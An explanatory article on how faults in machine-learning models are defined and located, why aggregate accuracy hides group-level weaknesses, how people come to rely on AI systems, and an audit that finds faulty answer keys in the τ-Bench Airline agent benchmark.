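# How people find faults in machine-learning models, and why pass-or-fail statistics hide them

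## What it means to find a fault in a learned system

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Image classifiers, game-playing agents and the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants are all learned systems. Their developers usually test them by running them on a large set of cases and counting how often the output is right. This gives an aggregate score, which is a single figure, such as accuracy or pass rate, averaged over the whole test set.

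Someone who works with a model has to decide whether to accept a particular output, such as a risk prediction shown to a doctor or a code change proposed to a programmer. The model's average performance on thousands of other cases helps only a little with that decision. Knowing where the model tends to go wrong would help more. Researchers who study how people learn this have borrowed much of their vocabulary from software engineering.

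### Failures and faults

Engineers who build dependable computers distinguish a failure from its cause. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service that a system delivers deviates from correct service. It defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the bad internal state that leads to a failure. Faults can lie dormant. Suppose a payroll program has a line that divides by the number of staff in a department. That line is the fault, and fault localisation here means finding it. The fault exists from the day somebody writes the line, but the program fails only in a month when a department has no staff.

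Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) applied the terms to AI agents in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, an experiment in which players reviewed a StarCraft agent. They define a failure as any visible decision that is inadequate by the particular user's standards, even if the agent recovers later, and a fault as the erroneous reasoning behind it. An agent can also reason badly but choose well by luck, which is a fault without a failure. These definitions can be extended to classifiers and chatbots. A failure is then a single output or action that is wrong or not good enough for the user's purpose, a fault (or bug) is the underlying cause of one or more failures, and fault localisation is identifying where a fault lies.

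### Where the terms stop fitting

Unlike the payroll fault, a fault in a trained model often has no specific location. *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* (Groce, Kulesza and colleagues, 2014) examines classifiers that ordinary users train for themselves, for instance to sort email. Such a classifier can mislabel a message even if the programmers implemented the learning algorithm correctly. The training examples may be noisy, too few, or different from the messages that arrive in real use, or the model may be too simple for the distinction it has to draw. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) therefore recognizes that a bug may be in the data, the learning program or the underlying software framework.

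Groce and colleagues concluded that the location of a fault depends on what the user can do about it. The same misfiled email can therefore have different faults. If the user can only supply more labelled messages, the fault has no specific location, and it goes away once the user has supplied enough. If the user can adjust how much weight the classifier gives to particular words, the fault is a word with too little weight. If the user can write explicit rules, the fault is a missing rule.

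In one experiment on neural networks, much of what looked like poor fault finding came from the assumption that each fault had a single location. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, ran four automatic tools on networks with mistakes in their design or training settings. They scored the tools on recall and precision, two measures used throughout research on fault finding. Recall is the share of the known faults that a person or tool reports, and precision is the share of the reports that are known faults. Someone who files eight reports, four of which match different items on a list of ten known faults, has a recall of 40% and a precision of 50%. Measured against the one known repair for each network, the best average recall was 0.31. The researchers then searched for other repairs, training each candidate ten times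 and keeping those that performed at least as well as the known one. With these on the list, the best recall rose to 0.61.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, later gave the task to GPT-4, by then already an old language model, which reached an average recall of 0.91. That is a strong result, but for a fairly easy kind of fault, because GPT-4 was given the faulty training program, which a person using the finished model doesn't have.

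The other difficulty is deciding what counts as wrong. Testers call whatever settles this question the oracle. In machine learning the oracle is usually the labelled data, but Seca (2021) warns in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* that data do not always represent the problem correctly. For a personal email filter, the only oracle is the person who owns the inbox. Khanna and colleagues similarly argue that only the pilots and carers who take advice from an AI system know the circumstances, and that several different responses might turn out well. Two users can then disagree about whether an output is a failure without either being mistaken. Personal standards matter little in some other tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a stop sign.

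Even an undisputed failure may not matter much. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) notes that one or a few incorrect results do not necessarily indicate a bug, since developers accept these systems on statistical measures and expect some errors. However, *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) observes that near one bug in a model there are many similar ones that expose the same defect. It is therefore important to find out whether similar cases also fail. A bug class is a describable set of cases that fail in the same way or for the same reason. For example, a detector that misses one stop sign on a snowy road has failed once, but stop signs in snow are a bug class if it misses them regularly. The claim that it does is a failure hypothesis until someone has checked it on new photographs.

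### Three senses of "where"

When people ask where a model's fault lies, they may mean a component of its reasoning, a region of its inputs, or a step in one of its runs.

Components matter most in systems with recognisable parts. An agent that plans ahead, for example, may have one part that predicts what will happen after a move and another that scores the predicted situation, and either can cause a bad move. To tell which part is at fault, a person needs an explanation, meaning a display intended to show why the model gave an output, such as highlighted pixels in an image or the tree of moves that an agent considered. Khanna and colleagues define localisation as finding the component of the explanation that reveals the erroneous reasoning. The method therefore depends on how accurately the display reflects the model's computation.

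Regions of the inputs call for a different kind of evidence. A slice is a subset of the data, ideally one that a person can describe in words, on which somebody measures performance separately. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, turn a failure hypothesis into a measurement on a slice. For a set of test cases $D$ and a slice $\Phi$ within it, they compute

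$$\text{Gap} = \text{accuracy on } D - \text{accuracy on } \Phi$$

and call the hypothesis correct if the gap exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, a detector that finds 70% of all stop signs would have to find fewer than 50% of the snowy ones. The test establishes that the model does worse there. It leaves open why, and a weak slice may contain several bug classes with separate causes, or a bug class may spill over its edges.

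When an agent acts over time, a fault can be traced to a particular step. The evidence is the trace (or log), the full record of a run with its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes traces of dozens or hundreds of steps in which a single early decision introduces the error that makes the task fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give the standard definition of that decision. Step $t$ of a failed run is a decisive error if the run succeeds when the action at that step is replaced with a correct one, everything before it stays the same and the later steps are allowed to adjust. If several steps meet this definition, the earliest one counts.

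In an example from *DeFA* (2026), one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent uses the table to compare two rankings at step 16, and a wrong count appears at step 19. The human annotation puts the fault at step 16, but a reader who stopped at the wrong count would have blamed step 19. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against assigning responsibility to the last visible error, because doing so "confuses detection with cause".

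In practice, experts generally apply this definition by judging from the log which correction would have saved the run, and they are often unsure. Zhang and colleagues' three annotators marked between 15% and 30% of their judgements as uncertain. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports first-round agreement on the faulty step of 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance; the annotators reached unanimity after discussion. Kim and colleagues, in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), doubt that unanimity is the right goal. Their experts differed over the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases, and some of the disagreement was reasonable. For example, an analyst who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will fault a different step from one who thinks writing code first was fine. The user's own standard therefore determines which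 plan is correct, as well as what counts as a failure.

A single failure can have a location in all three senses. For example, a coding agent might edit the wrong file because its search tool ranks an outdated copy first. The component is the search tool, the step is the one where the agent opens the outdated copy, and the region of inputs is projects that contain outdated copies. A developer repairing the agent will care most about the tool and the step. A user deciding whether to give the agent the next project can do little with either, but can first check the project for outdated copies.

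### Two systems that both score 90%

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. If a test set falls into groups, and group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the cases and has accuracy $a_g$, then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \sum_g w_g\, a_g$$

Systems with very different accuracies on each group of cases can get the same overall score. For example, a test might have 1,000 cases, 900 ordinary and 100 rare. System A gets 855 of the ordinary cases (95%) and 45 of the rare ones (45%) right. System B gets 90% of each group right, which is 810 ordinary cases and 90 rare ones. Both systems get 900 cases right and score 90%, as would a system that got every ordinary case right and every rare case wrong.

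Now add a user who is right 80% of the time alone, on ordinary and rare cases alike, and who can tell the two apart. The number of right decisions out of 1,000 depends on when the user follows the system:

| The user follows the system | With System A | With System B |
|---|---|---|
| always | 900 | 900 |
| on ordinary cases only | 935 | 890 |
| on rare cases only | 765 | 810 |
| never | 800 | 800 |

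A user who knows about A's weak group can follow A on ordinary cases, where it gets 855 right, and decide the rare ones themselves, getting 80 right. That is 35 more correct decisions than following A on every case. A user who wrongly believes A is weak on ordinary cases, and so follows it only on rare ones, does worse than one who ignores A. With B, following the system in only one group gives fewer correct decisions than following it in both. If all mistakes are equally serious and the user's effort doesn't matter, the best rule is to follow the system in any group where it is more accurate than the user, regardless of its 90% overall accuracy.

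Reaching 935 depends on spotting the rare cases in time. A user who recognises only half of them and lets A handle the rest ends up at about 917.

Researchers call the aim here appropriate reliance, which means following the system where it is right and overriding it where it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) contrast it with over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. They add that someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system may perform well, but is merely complying rather than relying on it appropriately. By this standard even the 935 falls short, because the user still accepts A's 45 errors on ordinary cases and overrides 45 correct outputs on rare ones. Accuracy by group doesn't show whether a particular output is right, though it is often the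 best information available in advance.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can learn such a pattern from experience. Paid online workers played a game in which an AI adviser judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and declining the advice earned nothing, so accepting was profitable on average only where the adviser was right more than 80% of the time. When errors fell only on objects that fitted a simple description, such as small circles, the share of workers who chose correctly grew over the rounds. In another version, the adviser erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the description and 15% of those that did not, and the share stayed close to half. Coloured shapes are much simpler than medical records, but the difficulty probably gets worse with richer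 inputs, because scores in the same experiments generally fell as the number of visible features rose.

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) argued that aggregate metrics limit understanding of AI systems. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Study rethinking how we report AI research*, it recommended, among other things, that developers release the result on every test case so that outsiders can do their own analyses. In VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*, Burnell gave the example of a chatbot that scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam. A law firm could not decide from that score whether to use the chatbot, because the questions it failed might be the ones that matter most in the firm's work or come up most often.

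The aggregate score is still useful. It estimates how many errors to expect when nobody will review individual outputs, as with a filter that runs unattended, and it is a sensible way to rank systems or to notice that an update has made one worse. It also has less sampling error than scores on subsets of the cases. A score of 90% on 1,000 cases has a standard error of about one percentage point, while System A's 45% on 100 rare cases has one of about five, and a score on a dozen cases can be badly misleading. Using the aggregate score in these ways assumes that the mix of cases stays fixed. If rare cases came to make up half of the work, System A would be right 70% of the time and System B still 90%, although neither system had changed.

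## Why a more accurate language model can serve its users worse

An aggregate score predicts how a model will perform on a fixed mix of cases. The mix of email that reaches a spam filter hardly depends on how good the filter is, but users of a general-purpose language model choose the mix themselves. They bring the requests they expect the model to handle, and they base those expectations partly on how it handled earlier ones. A new model can therefore change which questions people ask, as well as how many of them it gets right.

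*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies this with a mathematical framework and a large survey. In one of its examples, a business owner is considering using a language model to answer client emails. No benchmark covers those emails, so the owner tries a few requests and guesses how the model will do on the rest. The paper calls the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function. After a model $f$ answers a question $x'$, the function gives a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that $f$ will answer another question $x$ correctly.

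### Scores on a test and scores in use

Let $t(x, f(x))$ be 1 if model $f$ answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it does not. On a test in which question $x$ has a fixed share $p(x)$, the model's score is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,t(x, f(x))$$

When people choose the questions, the score becomes

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\,t(x, f(x))$$

where $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of question $x$ among those that people give to this particular model. The model now affects the score in two ways, through its answers and through what people decide to ask it.

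Suppose one model correctly answers every question its rival does, and some others. Under the first formula, it can never score lower than its rival on any test, but under the second it can. Vafa and colleagues prove this with an extreme case, in which users bring the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right. The better model then scores 0 and the weaker model scores 1. Nobody behaves like that, but the proof shows that better answers alone don't guarantee better performance in use.

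Their more realistic example is a mathematics test with 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model 1 gets only the arithmetic right and scores 33%. Model 2 gets everything right except single-variable calculus and scores 67%. People who try Model 1 soon see that it is good only for arithmetic. People who watch Model 2 solve multivariable problems assume that it can also solve the easier single-variable ones, as a student could, so they trust it with everything.

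| | Questions asked | Right | Wrong | Score in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, trusted with arithmetic | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Model 2, trusted with all three subjects | 300 | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Model 2, if users knew about the gap | 200 | 200 | 0 | 100% |

Whether Model 2 serves its users worse depends on how much harm a mistake does, because its users also get twice as many right answers. Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer that the user relies on loses $\alpha$ points, and a question the user never asks counts for nothing. Model 1 then scores 100 points and Model 2 scores $200 - 100\alpha$, so Model 2 is worse when $\alpha > 1$, that is, when a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good. This is surely true for someone calculating a drug dose, but it may not be for a student checking homework.

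Users who knew about the gap would get 200 points from Model 2 at any value of $\alpha$. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic treatment of AI systems that are reliable in some places and unreliable in others nearby, likewise argues that adoption depends on both average quality and whether users can find the reliable regions.

### What people infer from one answer

The example assumes that people generalize from hard calculus to easy calculus. To find out how people actually generalize, Vafa and colleagues surveyed workers on Prolific, an online recruitment platform. For each pair of questions, a respondent estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one correctly, then saw how the model had answered the other and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks: MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and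 BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen because language models found them difficult. Each respondent judged 15 pairs, and the researchers collected 18,972 judgments in all.

In a pilot with random pairs, most people did not change their estimate, so the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and they drew most of the next stage's pairs from its top predictions. The finished dataset is therefore full of pairs on which people generalize. It is useful for studying how people generalize, but not for estimating how often they do so in everyday use.

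People's inferences were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT identified the one that did about 81% of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right scored 60%, and GPT-4, prompted with ten examples, scored 64%. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. BERT's average predicted chance of a change in belief was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Difficulty also seemed to matter, since a right answer to an easy question did little for people's confidence about a hard one, while a wrong answer to the easy question hurt it. One respondent wrote, "This question is just math, it should know."

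These are sensible ways to judge a person. In a small side study, Vafa and colleagues had respondents make the same kind of guess about people and language models, without telling them which was which. The questions were high-school chemistry problems and short logic puzzles. Respondents' guesses about people were more accurate. People were right more often than models when respondents were confident of a right answer, and wrong more often when respondents expected a mistake. The human answers came from only 15 people and two kinds of task, so the result is suggestive at best.

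### The reversal when mistakes are costly

The researchers then asked how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models: Alpaca, StripedHyena Nous, Mistral Instruct, three sizes of Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each question, let $y$ be 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let $b$ be a person's belief that it would be right. The match earns

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

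so confidence earns credit when the model is right and doubt earns credit when it is wrong. The researchers divided the total by the largest credit available, which puts every score between 0 and 1. The weight $\alpha$ again stands for the cost of a mistake. A person facing that cost should use the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 50% for $\alpha = 1$ and 99% for $\alpha = 99$. Four of the eight models show the pattern:

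| Confidence needed before using the model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

When right and wrong answers count equally, GPT-4 has the best score of all eight models. It still leads when wrong answers get 90% of the weight, but at 99% it has the worst score, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, has the best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which leads them to use the models too widely when mistakes are serious.

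The evidence for this is weaker than the theory. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca at 99% is only 0.013, on a sample of 500 question pairs per model. The beliefs are also estimates from BERT rather than answers from people who had seen these eight models work. The point at which the ranking flips depends on the scoring rule. With cross-entropy, a standard penalty for confident wrong predictions, GPT-4 still had the best score at 95% and fell to last place only at 99%.

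The score also doesn't reflect how many questions a model gets wrong. With $\alpha = 99$, wrong answers carry nearly all the weight, so the score is close to people's average doubt on the questions that a model gets wrong. The number of those questions cancels out when the researchers divide by the available credit. By this reading, people were a little over 60% confident in both models' wrong answers, and slightly more confident in GPT-4's. Suppose a strong model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and a weak one gets 600 wrong. If users accept 63% of the strong model's errors and 61% of the weak model's, they end up with 126 wrong answers from the strong model and 366 from the weak one. The table is therefore evidence that people were slightly worse at anticipating GPT-4's errors, but not that they would have been better off with Alpaca.

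### Models from 2025 and 2026

All eight models came out in 2023, and their particular mistakes are now out of date. The largest Llama-2, for instance, worked out a quantity in economics correctly and then got a line of basic arithmetic wrong. Later studies provide evidence on whether newer models still depart from the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses and, separately, on whether people still expect models to follow it.

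*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that exams work for people because people usually misunderstand a concept in one of a few familiar ways, and a few well-chosen questions can rule all of them out. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. The same questions are a valid test of a language model only if it misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do.

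"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing examples and 40% of the time at editing them. They were wrong a little over a quarter of the time when deciding whether something was an example, where guessing would be wrong half the time. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that did not rhyme. A user who expected a model to apply a concept correctly because it had defined it correctly would often have been let down. The paper's comparison with people assumes that anyone who can define a concept can also use it, which is generous to people. The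 models tested are also well behind current ones.

Recent evidence suggests that as models have improved, the difficulty of a question for people has become a poorer guide to its difficulty for a model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used simple statistical probes to read a model's internal activations before it answered. The probes predicted how hard people found a question much better than they predicted whether the model would succeed. When the researchers let models reason for longer, the difficulty that the probes predicted for the model tracked difficulty for people less and less closely.

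*The Shared Word* (November 2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, found the opposite gap from the calculus example. All three human judgments collected for each puzzle were wrong on 43 of the puzzles, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of those 43. The researchers inspected the puzzles by hand but found no single cause. Someone who assumed that a puzzle too hard for people must be too hard for the model would have rejected many correct answers. Still, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people got right. Aya Expanse 32B, a smaller model, solved 17.8% of the puzzles that everyone missed and 46.8% of those that everyone solved.

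Even a more careful tester can generalize too far. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), researchers had language models predict different facts from the same dataset. Success at predicting one fact often did not carry over to another, and knowledge of the general subject did not explain the differences. They conclude that people have to test a model on a prediction task before relying on it for that task.

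*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence against this. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) tested the role of difficulty with maths problems on which ChatGPT's performance was uncorrelated with how hard people found them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict ChatGPT's success, even after watching it many times. This could lead them to use it too much or too little. Overuse became less common when the experimenters made the AI seem less like a person.

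A more recent experiment found no clear evidence that errors on simple tasks put users off more than errors on complex ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success paid 50 cents. The researchers expected errors on simple diagrams to lower bids more, because they are more surprising. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

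More errors lowered the average bid, but only slightly, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. For someone who took the demonstration at face value and did not mind risk, a tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 45 cents and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25. But participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may also have doubted their own ability. The finding about difficulty is limited too, because it concerns the average bid. People who saw errors on simple diagrams might have bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, as they should, and the average would barely have changed.

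### Stated and observed accuracy

Users often also have a developer's reported accuracy to go on. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested what people do with such a figure. Online workers read about real speed dates, including how one dater had rated the other, and predicted whether that dater wanted a second date. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. After 20 dates they learned their own accuracy and the model's, then judged 20 more.

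In the first experiment, 1,994 people saw the same predictions from the model. Some heard nothing about its accuracy, and others heard that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large earlier dataset. The researchers had built four models, one with each of these accuracies, and picked dates on which all four made the same prediction. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from the stated accuracy alone.

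When people's first guess differed from the model's prediction, they switched to the model's side more often if they had been told it was 90% or 95% accurate than if they had been told 60%, 70% or nothing. But stated accuracy accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how often people switched, and this fell to about 1.4% once they had seen that the model was right on 80% of the first 20 dates. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

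Two further experiments varied the accuracy that people observed. In the second experiment, with 757 people, the model was right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates. After a perfect run, people who had been told the model was 90% accurate still followed it more than people who had been told 60%. After the 55% run, the researchers could not detect a difference. In the third, with 1,042 people, the stated figures were 50% and 90%, and the observed ones were 55%, 80% and 100%. Whichever figure people had been told, observed accuracy affected how often they followed the model. With the wider gap between stated figures, stated accuracy also had an effect, even after a poor run.

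People seem to have compared the model's observed accuracy with their own. In the first experiment, they relied on the model more in the second half even if they had heard it was 90% or 95% accurate and then saw it get only 80% right. Nearly all of them had scored below 80% themselves. But among people who had heard 90% and then saw 55%, those who had scored even lower than the model did not clearly come to rely on it more.

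So the accuracy figure was useful to people. In the first half of the first experiment, all but 68 of the 1,994 people would have scored higher by following the model every time. But neither the stated nor the observed figure indicated which dates the model got wrong, and people could not work this out themselves because they received no feedback on individual dates. They could adjust how often they followed the model, but had little basis for choosing when to follow it.

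People also seemed to treat the observed accuracy as more reliable than it was. A score of 80% on 20 dates has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Yin and colleagues point out that someone who happens to see a few early mistakes may come to distrust an accurate model.

### Errors that people can learn

To decide when to follow a model, people need feedback on individual cases, and the model's errors must follow some pattern. The assembly-line game that Bansal and colleagues used in *Beyond Accuracy* met both conditions. After each object, workers learned whether the AI adviser had been right. The researchers call the division between the inputs a model gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. They varied how simple the boundary was to describe and how consistently the adviser's errors followed it.

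One worker's record shows the steps from a single failure to a bug class. The adviser was wrong on every small circle and right on everything else. After a costly mistake on a small red circle, the worker began to override the adviser on small red circles. The next losses came from small blue circles, which confused the worker for a while before the worker began to override the adviser on those too. Then the worker made another mistake on a small red circle. After that, around round 45, the worker seemed to realise that colour was irrelevant, and played almost perfectly from then on. The worker's first hypothesis was right but too narrow, and the worker had to see failures in different colours to widen it.

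More complicated error boundaries were harder to learn. Teams scored higher when one description, such as "red squares", covered all the errors than when the errors fell into two groups, such as red squares and small circles. Irregular errors also lowered performance. When the adviser was always right outside the description but wrong on only 70% or 85% of the objects inside it, workers still improved with practice, though more slowly. Practice hardly helped only when errors fell on both sides of the boundary.

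The payoffs help to explain this last result. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. When the adviser was always right outside the description, accepting its advice there earned 4 cents an object. When it was wrong on 15% of those objects, accepting earned an average of only $0.85 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 1$ cent. Accepting was still the best strategy, but it now lost 16 cents about one time in seven, and workers who stopped doing it gave up very little.

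Each condition in these experiments had only 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying. This may also have removed some who tried but never found the pattern, so the results probably make learning look somewhat easier than it was. Bansal and colleagues still conclude that, of two models with similar accuracy, a developer should choose the one with more predictable errors, and that a slightly less accurate model may be the better choice if people can learn where it fails.

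### Updates that break expectations

What people learn about a model's errors can become wrong overnight when the developer replaces it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied this problem, and found that an update which makes a model more accurate can make the team of person and model less accurate. They borrowed the idea of compatibility from software engineering, where a compatible update is one that keeps everything built on the old version working. For a model, it is a proportion:

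$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

An invented example shows how the harm arises. Out of 1,000 cases, the old version of a model gets all 800 ordinary ones right and all 200 unusual ones wrong. The user has learned this, so they follow the model on ordinary cases and decide the unusual ones themselves, getting 80% of those right. Together, the user and the model get 960 cases right. The new version gets all 200 unusual cases right but makes 100 new errors scattered among the ordinary ones. The model's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. The new version is still right on 700 of the 800 cases the old version got right, so its compatibility with the old version is 87.5%.

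A user who carries on as before now gets 700 ordinary cases and 160 unusual ones right. The total of 860 is down from 960, even though the model itself gets 100 more cases right than it used to. Learning the new pattern recovers only part of the loss. The model is now more accurate than the user on both groups of cases, so the user does best by following it everywhere, which gets 900 right. This is still below 960 because the old errors were easy to recognise and the new ones are not. If the 100 new errors also fitted a simple description, a user who learned it could decide those cases alone and get 980 right in total.

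An aggregate score would show this update only as an improvement. On three high-stakes classification tasks, the researchers found that standard learning algorithms did not produce compatible updates. They proposed adding a penalty during retraining for errors on cases that the old version got right. By adjusting the penalty, a developer can choose how much accuracy to give up so that what users have learned about the model still applies.

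## An airline customer-service benchmark: what the pass rates concealed

People can misjudge a model because their expectations are wrong or because the test itself contains errors. A test may mark correct actions as wrong, or wrong ones as right, and neither error shows in the pass rate. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in the logs of agents' runs on τ-Bench Airline, a widely used test of customer-service agents. They concluded that half of its 50 tasks were faulty.

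### How the benchmark scores an agent

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-Bench in June 2024. In the airline tasks, a language model handles requests to book, change or cancel flights. It has tools for reading and editing a database of customers and reservations, and a policy document with rules such as when a customer may cancel and who qualifies for compensation. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions about what the customer wants and, in some tasks, how hard to push for it.

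The score depends on very little of the conversation. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which evaluated many of the same agents, an agent succeeds only if it leaves the database in the expected state. Some tasks also require its messages to contain particular information. The expected state comes from an answer key, a list of correct actions that the benchmark's developers wrote for each task.

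An airline needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time, so evaluators usually report pass^k, the chance that $k$ independent attempts at a task all succeed. If an evaluator runs task $i$ a total of $n_i$ times and $c_i$ of those runs succeed, the estimate over $T$ tasks is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \binom{c_i}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n_i}{k}$$

For each task, the fraction is the share of sets of $k$ runs in which every run passed. With five runs per task and $k = 5$, it is 1 if all five runs passed and 0 otherwise.

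Kirgis and colleagues used pass^5, a strict measure. An agent that succeeds on 80% of independent attempts at every task has a pass^5 of $0.8^5$, or about 33%, and one that succeeds on 95% of attempts has a pass^5 of about 77%. An agent that always passes 40 of the 50 tasks and always fails the other ten also succeeds on 80% of attempts, but its pass^5 is 80%. The measure therefore penalises inconsistency much more than a fixed set of weaknesses. A task with a wrong answer key can look just like one of those weaknesses.

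### From failed runs to faulty tasks

The study covered 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models, but this matters less than usual because the faults were in the test.

The analysts first looked for tasks on which fewer than 5% of runs succeeded, and for tasks that more capable agents failed relatively more often than weaker ones. A very low success rate may just mean that a task is hard. The second pattern is more suspicious, because it can occur when an answer key breaks the airline's policy. An agent can then pass only by breaking the policy too, and a better agent is less likely to do that.

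The analysts drew on the logs of these tasks to write a rubric, a step-by-step procedure for deciding whether a failed run was the agent's fault or the benchmark's. A judge first checks that the benchmark marked the run as a failure, then blames the agent if it clearly broke the policy or ignored the customer's main requirements. If it did neither, the judge looks for a fault in the benchmark. The answer key may contradict the policy or what the agent's tools returned, or it may accept only one reading of the customer's instructions when they allow several.

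Two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied the rubric through Docent, a tool for searching agent logs. They received the prompt, the policy, the full log, the agent's submission and the answer key. According to the paper's main text, they did not receive the run's pass-or-fail result, but the rubric's first step requires it, so they probably did. The analysts then checked each task by hand and judged 25 to be faulty.

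After finishing, they discovered that a team at Amazon had already found many of the same problems. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, had audited the benchmark and released a corrected version. Measured against the 25 tasks on the newer list, the two language models and the Amazon audit did as follows:

| | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
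| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Cuadron and colleagues | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The language models missed few of the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. Their recall may be somewhat overstated, because the 50 tasks they labeled included those that shaped the rubric, and the analysts had the models' labels before making their own checks. The Amazon audit is a more independent comparison. The two human lists share 20 tasks, with five others only on the newer list and four only on Amazon's. Careful people therefore still disagreed about nine tasks, and their agreement, corrected for chance, is 0.64.

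Nine of the 25 tasks had answer keys that were inconsistent with the policy. In one example from Cuadron and colleagues, a customer complains about a delayed flight. The policy allows the agent to send a compensation certificate only after changing or cancelling the reservation. The customer wants neither, yet the answer key requires a $150 certificate, so an agent that follows the policy fails.

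Eight tasks had ambiguous instructions. One mentioned a "wasted" certificate without defining the term, and in another the simulated customer confused the direction of a flight. The remaining eight had database or grading errors. In one, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price. In another, the date of birth in the answer key did not match the one the tool returned.

Several of these faults form bug classes. Of the nine policy inconsistencies, five are cancellations that the policy forbids and three are certificates issued without the required change or cancellation. An auditor who understands one such task knows what to look for in others in the same class.

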